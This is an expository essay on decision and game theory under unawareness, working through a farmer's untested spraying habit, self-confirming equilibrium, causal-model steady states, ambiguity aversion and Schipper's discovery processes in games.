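# Learning from Observed Outcomes When Unforeseen Consequences Are Never Sampled

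## The problem: outcomes an agent never gets to see

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Much of its advice is to learn from experience by making a choice, observing what happens, and revising beliefs before choosing again. But this experience includes only the effects the agent noticed from the options it chose, so the agent may never correct a false belief about anything else.

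A farmer sprays his field every year and harvests 8 tonnes. He believes the field would yield 4 tonnes without the spray. It would actually yield 10, because the spray kills pollinators, which he has never thought about.

| | What he believes | What is true | What he sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 8 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 8 tonnes, every year |
| Leave the field unsprayed | 4 tonnes | 10 tonnes | nothing, since he never does it |

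Every harvest matches his beliefs. He loses 2 tonnes a year and thinks himself 4 tonnes ahead.

An *option* is something the farmer can do, in this case spray the field or leave it alone. The *outcome* is everything that follows from his choice, including the dead bees and any runoff into the ditch. *Feedback* is the part of the outcome that he observes, which here is the weight of the crop. Spraying is his *habitual option*, the one he takes every time because he currently believes it is best. *Exploration* would mean leaving the field unsprayed to learn what might happen, even though spraying looks better now.

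*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines an action as an intervention on some variables together with a list of the variables whose values the agent then gets to see. The agent values an action for its payoff today plus the discounted benefit of choosing better tomorrow, so it may give up some of today's payoff to explore. But the agent works out that benefit from the models it already takes seriously. The farmer is certain that an unsprayed field yields 4 tonnes, so he expects to lose 4 tonnes in a trial year and learn nothing, and given his beliefs he is right not to run the trial.

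### Uncertain or unaware

The farmer doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry, but he has both possibilities in mind. He never thinks about pollinators at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic literature, describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He compares it with Knight's older distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent has every relevant contingency in mind and can assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, the agent still has them all in mind but struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, the agent doesn't have some of the contingencies in mind.

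Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the word in the same way, for a failure to foresee. Their example is a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, but she was unaware in their sense because no such disease entered her thinking.

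Standard decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and, according to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), treats all uncertainty as not knowing which state is the true one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the listed states "known unknowns" and says the theory assumes a decision maker who never considers anything off the list.

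The farmer makes two mistakes that are easy to confuse. He falsely believes that an unsprayed field yields 4 tonnes, and he is unaware of pollinators, which is why he holds that belief and keeps holding it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) gives a similar example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when it is in fact committing fraud. The investor has thought about the firm's profits, but the sophisticated kind of fraud that his checks could not have caught may never have occurred to him.

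Holliday uses the case to argue against a definition from Modica and Rustichini, on which an agent is unaware of something if he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it. The farmer does not know that the unsprayed field would yield 4 tonnes, since this is false and nobody can know a falsehood. Because he thinks he knows it, he also does not know that he doesn't. By this definition, he is unaware of something he thinks about every spring. That seems a good reason to define unawareness by what the agent has in mind, without reference to knowledge.

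### Why unawareness is not probability zero

An unaware farmer may seem no different from one who gives the death of his pollinators probability zero, since both ignore that possibility when they decide. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* quotes a referee who reported that this view had become "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature.

Being unaware of an outcome is different from giving it probability zero. The probabilities of "the spray kills my pollinators" and "the spray does not kill my pollinators" must add up to one, so a farmer who gives zero to the first is certain that his bees are fine. An unaware farmer has no such certainty, because he has never considered whether his bees are fine. In Schipper's model, an agent's beliefs cover only events that the agent has the vocabulary to describe, and the probability of any other event is undefined rather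 than zero.

Symmetry means that an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation. Holliday's and Schipper's models both satisfy it, and Holliday notes that it helps distinguish unawareness from probability zero. Dekel and colleagues, who attribute the assumption to Modica and Rustichini, doubt that it is essential to unawareness and do not use it in their proofs.

Can anyone see the difference from outside, in what people choose? Schipper offers a test with three contracts for the sale of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Move it to the farm and let the farmer rent a field under one of three leases that differ in a single clause:

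- under the first, the tenant pays for any loss of pollinators;
- under the second, the landlord pays;
- under the third, the landlord pays, but the tenant owes him a fee if no loss occurs.

A tenant who gives the loss probability zero is indifferent between the first and second leases but turns down the third, because he is sure he would owe the fee. A tenant who is certain of the loss does not care about the fee and turns down the first. A tenant who is indifferent among all three fits neither description, because he overlooked the clause. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) formalizes this. An event is null for an agent if nothing that depends on it affects his choices, and the agent is unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null.

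An obvious weakness of the test is that the lease mentions pollinators, so a tenant who reads it carefully becomes aware of them. Schipper concedes that once the wording of an option can change what people have in mind, their choices reveal very little unawareness. He also shows that a modeller can reproduce an unaware agent's choices using probability zero, by merging the agent's small state space with the richer ones and assigning zero to sets of states that the agent does not reason about. His answer is that these zeros no longer represent anyone's beliefs. This is fair, but it means the distinction between unawareness and probability zero depends partly on what the agent is thinking.

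Ruling out an outcome differs from never having thought of it, and the difference affects how someone responds to a question. Suppose someone asks the farmer whether he loses many bees to that spray. The question carries no evidence, so if he had already considered the idea and given it probability zero, he has no reason to change his mind, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. But if he had never considered it, he may go and look.

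Dekel and colleagues showed that the problem goes deeper than the choice of a number. They make three assumptions:

- an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it holds, and does not know that he does not know;
- an agent never knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it;
- an agent who is unaware of an event is unaware of being unaware of it.

Add a fourth, standard in models of knowledge, that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Now suppose that the farmer is unaware of the pollinator loss, and call that fact about him *U*. By the third assumption he is unaware of *U*. By the first, he does not know that he does not know *U*. But by the second, "he does not know *U*" is true in every state, and so by the fourth he does know it. That is a contradiction, and the only way out is that he was never unaware of anything. Writing K for "knows", U(E) for "unaware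 of E" and Ω for the set of all states, the whole proof fits on a line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

They attribute the problem to the standard model's use of one list of states as both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the agent's own. An agent who has never thought of pollinators should have a less complete list. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish what people thought it did, and that at most one of three notions of awareness resists standard treatment. Holliday avoids the result by slightly weakening one of the axioms. This dispute is about how to represent unawareness mathematically, and the farmer faces the same problem whichever side is right.

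### Learning and discovery

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which an agent discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived before. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe the same contrast in terms of the Bayesian's universe, which shrinks with new information and expands with growing awareness.

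Suppose the farmer thinks an unsprayed field might yield 3, 4 or 5 tonnes. If a trial year yields 4, he learns by ruling out the other two. Thinking of pollinators for the first time is discovery. A trial year that yields 10 falls between learning and discovery. It rules out every yield he had in mind but doesn't show him the cause, and he may put it down to the weather or good seed. Halpern and colleagues deal with such shocks by giving the agent fallback beliefs to use when it observes something its current beliefs ruled out. They note that these fallbacks are the analyst's model of how the agent will react, and that the agent need not hold them consciously. They do not model where the new idea comes from. How to divide belief between old possibilities and new ones is a separate problem with its own rules.

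Whether the farmer is missing an idea or has dismissed it also depends on how finely we describe his problem. Karni and Vierø define a state by what each act would lead to. With two acts (spray or don't) and three possible harvests (4, 8 or 10 tonnes), there are nine conceivable states, including the true one, in which he harvests 8 tonnes with the spray and 10 without. Under this description, the farmer can conceive of the truth but gives it no weight. If we add pollinators to the description as a variable, he is missing an idea. Halpern and colleagues suggest treating an agent who systematically neglects a variable as unaware of it, or at least unaware of its relevance. The farmer may well know what a bee is and still be unaware in the second sense.

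Other people could tell the farmer what he is missing, but whether they will depends on what they stand to gain. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) shows this for a buyer who has not thought of all the costs a contractor might have. If she is unaware only of high costs, the contractors who have them tell her, because otherwise she would make them no acceptable offer. If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her. Similarly, if the farmer's only well-informed acquaintance sells spray, that person may not tell him about its effect on bees.

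### Three ways a consequence goes unsampled

In the original example, the farmer **never tries the alternative**, so he never sees its 10-tonne harvest. This version is the easiest to fix, at least in principle, because a single unsprayed year would produce a harvest that contradicts his beliefs.

In another version, the spray seeps into a neighbour's well, **where he does not look**. The option he chooses now causes harm every year, but he misses it because he only weighs the crop. A year without spraying would not help, because he would weigh the crop again while the well recovered unobserved. He would have to start checking the well, and it is hard to see why he would do that before he had thought of wells.

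The effect may also be **slow or rare**. Suppose the pollinators need three years to come back. The first three unsprayed harvests are 4 tonnes each, as the farmer predicted, and the field gives 10 tonnes a year only from the fourth year. If he runs a one-year trial, he will keep his false belief and think he has tested it. To learn the truth, he must give up 12 tonnes over three years and then wait six more years to earn them back at 2 tonnes a year, so he won't start if he expects the yield to stay at 4 tonnes.

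For the rare case, suppose the spray does damage only in a kind of drought that comes one year in fifty. The farmer has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98 to the twentieth power) of working for twenty years without such a drought. If one comes, he sees a single ruined crop in a very dry year, and the drought seems enough to explain it.

### Why repeating a habit cannot show what it causes

The spray's effect is the harvest with it minus the harvest without it. The true effect is 8 minus 10, a loss of 2 tonnes, but the farmer believes it is 8 minus 4, a gain of 4. He sprays every year, so he never measures the harvest without it.

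Even a perfect Bayesian could not learn the unsprayed yield from sprayed harvests alone. Suppose a farmer considers two hypotheses, that the unsprayed field yields 4 tonnes and that it yields 10. Both predict 8 tonnes after spraying. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is one, so his odds are the same after thirty harvests as before the first. This holds in variable weather too, as long as both hypotheses predict the same distribution of sprayed harvests. The original farmer is worse off because he hasn't considered that the unsprayed field might yield 10 tonnes.

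Halpern and colleagues illustrate this problem with an invented tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. On any day with the ritual, the true model and the tribe's model both predict a sunrise. Skipping the ritual once would show which model is right, but doing so would be irrational given what the tribe believes. Halpern and colleagues call such a pairing of belief and action a steady state.

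In the other example, the agent does discover the consequence he failed to foresee. A governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and the locals start breeding them. He hadn't thought of snake breeding, just as the farmer hadn't thought of pollinators, but he finds out because the breeding results from the option he chose and affects the one thing he is watching, the number of snakes. Repeating a habit can therefore expose a false belief about what will happen under the habit, but not one about what would happen if the agent did something else.

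An agent can even observe a harm without realizing that its own actions contribute to it. Karni and Vierø recall the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors saw the fever but did not conceive that the bowls were spreading it, and with all the beds standing in water, they could not see how patients would have fared without the bowls.

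The farmer could get the missing comparison without running an experiment. His sprayer might break down one spring, or he might notice that a neighbour who cannot afford the spray does rather well. He might also run a trial, stop a year too soon and conclude that he was right to spray, or he might keep spraying until he retires. To know which of these to expect, we need evidence about when learning from one's own outcomes ends unawareness and when it cannot.

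## Equilibrium theory: false models that an agent's own choices never contradict

Unlike the farmer's field, people react to one another's plans, and often the only direct way to learn how someone would respond to a move is to make it. Game theorists use the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which nobody makes the move that would correct a mistake. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine require that each player does what is best for him given his beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct about every move that actually occurs. His beliefs about moves that never occur may be wrong, and repeating the game will not correct them. Schipper treats this equilibrium as the natural end point of a learning process, and also credits Battigalli, who wrote about it in 1987.

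### A tenant who never asks

Suppose a tenant's barn has a leaking roof. Each year he can ask his landlord to repair it or keep quiet.

| What the tenant does | What the landlord does | Tenant gets | Landlord gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Asks | repairs the roof | 3 | 1 |
| Asks | evicts him | 0 | 0 |

The landlord would repair the roof, because he prefers 1 to 0. But the tenant believes the landlord would evict him, so he compares 2 with 0 and keeps quiet. Every year he gets the 2 he expected instead of the 3 he would get by speaking up.

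This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, so the landlord's strategy includes how he would answer a request the tenant never makes. Given that answer, the tenant's best reply is to ask.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, state the conditions more exactly. They imagine large populations of players who meet new opponents each round, so that nobody has a reason to sacrifice today's payoff to influence an opponent's later behaviour. Player *i* uses a strategy *s\**, and the other players' strategies follow some true distribution σ\*. After each round he receives a message, which is his feedback, and over many rounds he learns how often each message arrives when he plays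 *s\**. Write Σ(*s\**, σ\*) for the set of all distributions that would have produced the same frequencies. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every strategy *s\** in use has some belief μ behind it such that

- μ gives weight only to distributions in Σ(*s\**, σ\*);
- no other strategy has a higher expected payoff than *s\** under μ.

A Nash equilibrium instead requires that *U*(*s\**, σ\*) ≥ *U*(*s*, σ\*) for every alternative *s*, where *U* is the player's expected payoff. Every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, because a player's experience never contradicts a correct belief. If feedback always reveals the others' play completely, Σ contains only σ\* and the two definitions are equivalent.

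When the tenant keeps quiet, he gets 2 whatever the landlord would have done, so Σ contains every possible probability of repair. Keeping quiet is best for him as long as he believes that probability is at most two thirds, and his experience never gives him a reason to change that belief.

Someone might object that this hardly differs from Nash equilibrium. If the landlord really did plan to evict anyone who asked, the tenant would be right to keep quiet, and the landlord would lose nothing by the plan because he would never have to carry it out. That would be a Nash equilibrium, and an outsider watching the two men could not distinguish it from the case where the tenant is wrong about the landlord's plan.

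Adding a second tenant shows the difference. Ann and Bob share a barn, and either can send the landlord an anonymous complaint. He would then repair the roof and pay for it by raising one tenant's rent, without knowing who had complained. The tenant whose rent goes up gets 0 and the other gets 3. If nobody complains, each gets 1. The landlord does equally well whichever rent he raises. Ann and Bob are each sure that their own rent would go up, so neither complains.

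Ann and Bob cannot both keep quiet in a Nash equilibrium. Let *p* be the true probability that the landlord would raise Ann's rent. Ann is right to keep quiet only if 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, so *p* must be at least two thirds, and Bob is right only if 3*p* ≤ 1, so *p* must be at most one third. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one person loses by saying nothing. They can both keep quiet anyway because they can hold different false beliefs about how the landlord would respond, which neither has seen.

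### Two ways to learn about a move without making it

The first tenant might work out the truth by reasoning alone. If he knows that the landlord would get 0 from evicting him and 1 from making the repair, and believes the landlord is rational, he can conclude that the landlord would not evict him. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines the equilibrium by letting players use information about one another's payoffs. This wouldn't help Ann and Bob, whose landlord has no preference between raising one rent and raising the other, or the farmer, whose bees have no strategy to reason about.

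The other way is to get feedback that does not depend on one's own choice. A commuter who hears on the radio how long every route took this morning learns about roads he never drives on. Battigalli and colleagues prove that if players observe their own payoffs, and what they can infer about the others' play does not depend on their own actions, then every self-confirming equilibrium is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. They call this kind of feedback a very strong assumption. The assumption fails for the tenant, who can find out how the landlord answers requests only by making one.

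False beliefs of this kind also matter for public policy. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call them "superstitions". The Lucas critique is the objection that relationships economists measure under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Fudenberg and Levine argue that a false belief about play off the usual path is central to both the critique and self-confirming equilibrium, though its effects differ between the two. The cobra bounty looks like an example of the problem Lucas described, since the governor knew how many snakes there were without a bounty but misjudged how people would respond to one.

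### Steady states with causal models

Halpern and colleagues study a single agent with false beliefs about what causes what. They describe the world with a finite set of variables. In the cobra example, the variables are whether there is a bounty, whether locals hunt snakes, whether they breed them, how large the snake population is (0, 1 or 2) and how well off the governor is.

A *structural equation* gives the value of one variable in terms of others. In the true model, a bounty leads locals both to hunt snakes and to breed them, and the remaining equations are

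snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

utility = −2 × snakes − (bounty × hunting)

where hunting, breeding and bounty are each 1 or 0. A *causal model* is a full set of such equations with no circular dependence. Some variables may also take their values from outside the model. Halpern and colleagues call a list of those outside values a *context*, and chance draws a new one each period. The model and the context together fix everything that happens. The true model, *M\**, stays the same throughout.

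The agent doesn't know *M\** and spreads her belief over several models. When she observes something, she discards any model under which it could not have happened and reweights the rest by Bayes' rule. If this rules out every model she believed possible, she turns to her fallback beliefs.

Intervening by offering a bounty means replacing the equation for the bounty with "bounty = 1" and leaving the other equations unchanged. This lets the agent use a model to predict the effects of something she has never done, but the predictions may be wrong if the model is wrong.

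She values an action *a* by adding today's utility to the discounted value of tomorrow's best choice, averaged over the models and contexts she considers possible:

Val(*a*, μ) = Σ [ Util(*Mᵃ*, *u*) + δ max Val(*a′*, μ′) ] π(*u*) μ(*M*)

Here *Mᵃ* is model *M* after the intervention, *u* is a context with probability π(*u*), μ is her current belief, μ′ is her belief after the observation she would make, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to tomorrow. The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available tomorrow.

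A *steady state* is a belief and an action that meet two conditions:

- the action has the highest value under the belief;
- whatever context arises, the observation that the action produces under *M\** leaves the belief unchanged.

The same action then remains optimal tomorrow. These conditions resemble those of self-confirming equilibrium, with nature in place of the opponents, but the match is not exact when outcomes are random.

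### The tribe and the governor

The tribe with its dawn ritual and the governor with his cobra bounty are each certain of a false model. The governor's model leaves out snake breeding, so in it a bounty reduces the snake population to 0.

| Action | What the agent expects to see | What would happen | Utility the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe performs the ritual | sunrise | sunrise | 9 |
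| Tribe skips the ritual | no sunrise | sunrise | 0 |
| Governor offers a bounty | snakes at 0 | snakes at 2 | −1 |
| Governor offers no bounty | snakes at 1 | snakes at 1 | −2 |

The tribe compares 9 with 0, so it performs the ritual every day.

Would a more patient tribe try a day without it? Suppose δ is 0.9. Performing the ritual every day is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. Halpern and colleagues put the value of skipping at 0, which is right for a tribe that never performs the ritual again. But their formula lets the agent choose afresh tomorrow, so skipping one day and then resuming should be worth 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81. The difference is 9, and it would still be 9 at any other value of δ. Patience makes information more valuable to an agent who expects to get some, but the tribe is certain it knows what a missed dawn would bring. (What patient players do when they are unsure is a question for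 Bayesian theory.)

The governor offers the bounty because he expects to pay out 1 and have no snakes, and a payoff of −1 is better than the −2 he gets without it. Instead the population rises to 2, which costs him 4 on top of the bounty, so his payoff is −5. He cannot explain this with his model, so he turns to his fallback beliefs, which happen to be the true model, and withdraws the bounty. His payoff returns to −2 and stays there.

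The governor was as certain as the tribe and saw no value in information, so he wasn't exploring. Halpern and colleagues give both of them the truth as a fallback. Only the governor learned it, because the action he thought best exposed his error, whereas the tribe thought the action that would have exposed its error was the worst.

The direction of a mistake therefore affects whether the agent discovers it. The governor tried something new because he was too optimistic about it, whereas the tribe is too pessimistic about what it has not tried and so will never try it. The farmer is also too pessimistic. If he had expected 12 tonnes from an unsprayed field, he would have stopped spraying, harvested 10 and learned that his estimate was too high.

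A false belief can also last without doing any harm. Suppose the governor had expected a bounty to cost 3 rather than 1. He would have compared −3 with −2 and never offered one, so he would have gone on believing that a bounty would rid him of snakes. That belief would be as durable as the tribe's, but he would still be making the right choice. So the persistence of a false belief doesn't show whether it harms the agent.

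The governor's quick recovery also depends on the fallback that Halpern and colleagues wrote into the example. A real governor who saw more snakes might instead decide that the bounty was too small and double it, because the evidence would show him that his model was wrong but not which model was right.

### When behaviour settles down, and when it doesn't

In a deterministic setting where the context is always the same, Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs and actions converge to a steady state. They assume that the true model is among those she could come to believe, if only as a fallback, and that she breaks ties consistently. Without randomness, each model predicts exactly one observation for each action, so her beliefs change only when an observation rules out a model. Because there are finitely many models, her beliefs eventually stop changing, and so does her action.

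The theorem rules out endless revision, but it doesn't guarantee that she converges to the truth. The tribe is in a steady state from its first morning, which satisfies the theorem.

Halpern and colleagues also show that in a deterministic steady state, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate payoff under her beliefs, so she has stopped exploring. With randomness, however, she may keep taking an action that she believes has a lower immediate payoff because she thinks it might be informative, although under the true model it never is.

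Convergence can fail too. In their third example, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left, and each choice either succeeds or fails. She considers two models, both false.

| | Chance of success with right | Chance of success with left |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
| The truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose she starts out thinking R is four times as likely as L, and chooses right. Each success multiplies the odds on R by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. One success and one failure together multiply them by 0.75. She actually succeeds about half the time, so a typical run of ten tries has five successes and five failures, which lowers the odds from 4 to about 0.95. She now thinks L is more likely, and if she considers only today's payoff, she switches to left. The same thing then happens in reverse. Halpern and colleagues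 show that she switches infinitely often.

The deterministic proof doesn't apply here because she never rules anything out. Both models allow both successes and failures, so the evidence can count against a model without eliminating it, and she never sees anything inexplicable that would make her turn to her fallback beliefs. Her record over many years would look strange to a statistician, since it shows a 50 per cent success rate on both sides and each of her models predicts 75 per cent on one of them, but she only compares R with L.

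She is stuck because she gave the true model no weight at the start. If she had given it even a little, she would have learned the truth from switching. Each spell on the right would have raised the true model's odds against R, and each spell on the left its odds against L.

Suppose she starts out certain of R. Bayes' rule keeps a probability of one at one unless something with probability zero happens, and everything she sees is possible under R. She therefore chooses right forever, expecting 75 successes in every hundred and getting about 50. This meets Halpern and colleagues' conditions for a steady state, but it isn't a self-confirming equilibrium as Battigalli and colleagues define it, because they require beliefs to match the long-run frequencies the agent observes, and hers don't.

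Economists call such an agent *misspecified*, meaning that the truth is not among the models she considers. Halpern and colleagues place their work in the literature on misspecification, alongside the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016 for agents of this kind. An equilibrium for these agents can't require their beliefs to fit the data exactly, because none of the models they consider may do so. It has to allow them to settle on a model that is only less wrong than the others. Which model that is can depend on what they do. In the example, L fits better as long as the agent chooses right, and R fits better as long as she chooses left.

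### Staying put because the alternative is ambiguous

Battigalli and colleagues show that an agent can also get stuck without any false beliefs, because he dislikes not knowing the odds. This dislike is called *ambiguity aversion*. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known.

Suppose the farmer thinks an unsprayed field might yield anything from 4 to 13 tonnes, a range that includes the true figure of 10. If he treats all these yields as equally likely, he expects 8.5 tonnes, which is more than the 8 he gets now, so he stops spraying and learns the true yield. If he judges each option by its worst case, he compares 8 with 4 and keeps spraying. He then never sees an unsprayed harvest, so his range never narrows.

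Battigalli and colleagues analyze a game in which a player has three options. He can take a safe payment of, say, 1.25. He can play a low-stakes game in which he guesses whether his opponent has chosen heads or tails, and gets 2 if he is right and 1 if he is wrong. Or he can play a high-stakes version that pays 4 or 0. The opponent wins whatever the player loses, so in any guessing game that people play regularly, opponents end up choosing heads half the time. The low-stakes game is then worth 1.5 on average, and the high-stakes game would be worth 2.

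A player who has played the low-stakes game for years knows that it is worth 1.5, but he doesn't know how opponents behave in the high-stakes game. If he is neutral about ambiguity, he will switch to the high-stakes game anyway. If he thinks heads has probability *p* there, guessing heads is worth 4*p* and guessing tails is worth 4(1 − *p*), and the better of these is always at least 2. He would leave the safe payment for the same reason, so the high-stakes game is the only choice he can keep making in the long run.

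If he dislikes ambiguity, he may instead worry that nearly all the high-stakes opponents choose heads, or that nearly all choose tails. Whichever he guesses, he might average 0. He has no such doubt about the low-stakes game, so he stays there.

To measure this, Battigalli and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of a strategy under ambiguity:

*V*(*s*, μ) = φ⁻¹( Σ φ(*U*(*s*, σ)) μ(σ) )

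The player works out his expected payoff *U* under each distribution σ that the opponents might be following, applies a function φ to each *U*, averages the results using his beliefs μ, and converts the average back into payoff units. If φ is linear, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, low expected payoffs count more than high ones. One version is φ(*U*) = −exp(−α*U*), in which a larger α means more ambiguity aversion.

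The belief that gives him the most reason to stay with his current choice puts equal weight on "they all choose heads" and "they all choose tails". Under that belief, the high-stakes game is worth 2 to a player with α close to 0 but only about 0.67 to one with α = 1. With a safe payment of 1.25, the thresholds are as follows.

| Aversion to ambiguity (α) | Habits that can last |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.26 | high-stakes game |
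| From about 0.26 to 2.4 | high-stakes or low-stakes game |
| Above about 2.4 | high-stakes game, low-stakes game or safe payment |

Their main theorem generalizes this pattern. If players become more averse to ambiguity, every existing self-confirming equilibrium survives, and new ones may appear. A player who has kept to one strategy for a long time knows its average payoff, so his aversion to ambiguity does not affect how he values it. The value of an untried strategy can only fall as his aversion grows. So if he had no reason to switch before, greater aversion does not give him one. The authors describe the result as a kind of status quo bias. The familiar strategy has an advantage because he has tried it, even if he has no attachment to it and judges it correctly.

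The theorem assumes that players observe their own payoffs. Battigalli and colleagues drop this assumption in a variant of the guessing game where the player never learns how well he did. He then learns nothing about the low-stakes game's value from years of playing it, so that game loses its advantage. A player who judges by the worst case now always takes the safe payment, which a neutral player never takes, so more aversion replaces one set of habits with another in this variant. The seepage into the neighbour's well is similar, because years of spraying have not made its full cost any less uncertain.

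A player can also avoid this problem by committing to a coin toss. Guessing heads or tails at random in the high-stakes game gets him 2 on average whatever the opponents do, so ambiguity no longer deters him. Battigalli and colleagues show that if players can commit to randomizing in this way, and observe their payoffs, ambiguity aversion adds no new equilibria. They leave randomization out of their main analysis because players may have no credible way to commit to following the coin once it has landed.

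Flipping a coin to decide whether to spray wouldn't help the farmer who judges by the worst case. Mixing guesses of heads and tails cancels out the uncertainty because the two guesses fail in opposite circumstances, but mixing sprayed and unsprayed years still leaves him exposed to the 4-tonne harvest. This doesn't contradict the result about randomizing, which concerns the habits that can last under some belief. Spraying could already last for a farmer who is certain of 4 tonnes. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds no new habit here, but it lets spraying last for a farmer who admits that he might be wrong.

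## Games with unawareness: what players discover and what stays hidden

The tenant with the leaking roof knew that his landlord might repair it or evict him, and was wrong only about which the landlord would do. But a player can also be unaware that a move exists. An ordinary game can't represent this, because it consists of a single tree of possible moves, and every player knows the whole tree even if she doesn't know where in it she is.

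Schipper starts with a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, but is unaware of one of the agent's possible actions. The principal could be a landowner with a meadow to mow, and the agent a contractor who asks for a deposit. In Schipper's example, the principal gets 0 and the agent gets 10. Suppose the other payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Landowner gets | Contractor gets |
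|---|---|---|
| She mows the meadow herself | 5 | 0 |
| He mows it carefully | 8 | 4 |
| He mows it in a hurry | 6 | 6 |
| He takes the deposit and leaves | 0 | 10 |

The landowner has the first three possibilities in mind. It has never occurred to her that he might take the deposit and leave.

### How to write the game down

Schipper uses two trees. The richer one has all four endings, and the poorer one is a copy without the last ending. A more complicated game may need a family of trees, each of which leaves out some moves of the fullest one. For any two trees, the family includes a smallest tree that contains them both. A player's tree contains only real moves, though it may omit some of them.

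In an ordinary game, an *information set* is the set of points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn. Here it also shows which tree she has in mind. The game begins at the top of the richer tree, but the landowner's information set at that point lies in the poorer one. She makes her choice in the poorer tree, and it takes effect in the richer one. The contractor's information set lies in the richer tree. He knows that she has the poorer tree in mind and that she assumes he does too.

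Schipper developed this way of writing games with Heifetz and Meier, and later added information sets at the end of play to represent feedback. If the contractor mows the meadow, the landowner's final information set is still in the poorer tree. If he takes the deposit, her final information set is in the richer tree, because she has now seen him do it. Schipper also requires each player to know her own payoff at the end, though not necessarily anyone else's.

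### A rational year that cannot happen twice

The landowner expects 8 or 6 if she hires the contractor and 5 if she does the mowing, so she hires him. He compares 4, 6 and 10 and takes the deposit. Both act rationally given what they have in mind. Schipper chose the example so that every solution concept economists had proposed for such games would select these choices.

Several of those concepts are called equilibria, but Schipper thinks the name is wrong because an equilibrium should be something players could reach by learning and then have no reason to leave. The landowner, however, ends the year aware of the richer game tree. The next year, she expects 0 from hiring the contractor, so she mows the meadow herself. Schipper calls games like this "self-destroying" because rational play changes a player's own understanding of the game.

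He therefore adds a condition to self-confirming equilibrium that the tree each player has in mind must not change during the game or at its end. The first year's game has no equilibrium of this kind. If the landowner hires the contractor, her tree changes, and if she doesn't, she is not acting rationally given the tree she has. Unawareness is the reason no such equilibrium exists, since every ordinary finite game has a Nash equilibrium and therefore a self-confirming one.

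### An ignorance that rational play preserves

Players may stop making discoveries before they all have the full game in mind, as Schipper's other example shows. In it, each player has an action that the other is unaware of. Suppose that if the contractor mows carefully, the hay will be good enough to sell, and the landowner can send him to town with it. Each would then get 12. She has thought of selling the hay, but he hasn't.

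In the first year, she hires him and he takes the deposit, as before. She discovers the trick with the deposit, but he discovers nothing. He believes that careful mowing would earn him 4, so he has no reason to try it, and the landowner can propose the sale only after he has mown carefully. From the second year on, she knows every move in the game and knows that he doesn't. She expects him to take the deposit again, so she mows the meadow herself. She then gets 5 and he gets 0 each year, although they could each get 12.

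The contractor would have prevented this if he had made the foolish choice to mow carefully in the first year, giving up 10 for what he believed was 4. The landowner would have sent him to town with the hay, and he would have discovered the sale. He would then mow carefully every year, because 12 is more than 10. She would never find out about the trick with the deposit, but not knowing would do her no harm, since he would no longer want to use it.

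If he foolishly took the deposit, she would discover that too, and then both would have the full game in mind. So irrational play can lead to views that rational play never reaches, and in this case to higher payoffs. Schipper's point is about the views and doesn't imply that foolish choices raise payoffs on average. The contractor could just as easily have mown the meadow in a hurry, which would have revealed nothing.

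### Why discovery comes to an end

Schipper defines the *discovered game* to follow the players from one round to the next. For each player, he takes the smallest tree that contains every tree she had in mind during the round or at its end, then moves her information sets up to that tree. The physical moves and payoffs stay the same, and she is no better at telling apart the events she could already conceive of. The discovered game depends only on what happened in the round, so strategies that lead to the same events lead to the same discoveries.

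A *discovery process* repeats this step: after each game, the players play the discovered game that replaces it. The process also requires an assumption about how they choose in each round. A *self-confirming game* reveals nothing new to any player when it is played, so the process never leaves it. The landowner's second-year game is self-confirming, with or without the hay.

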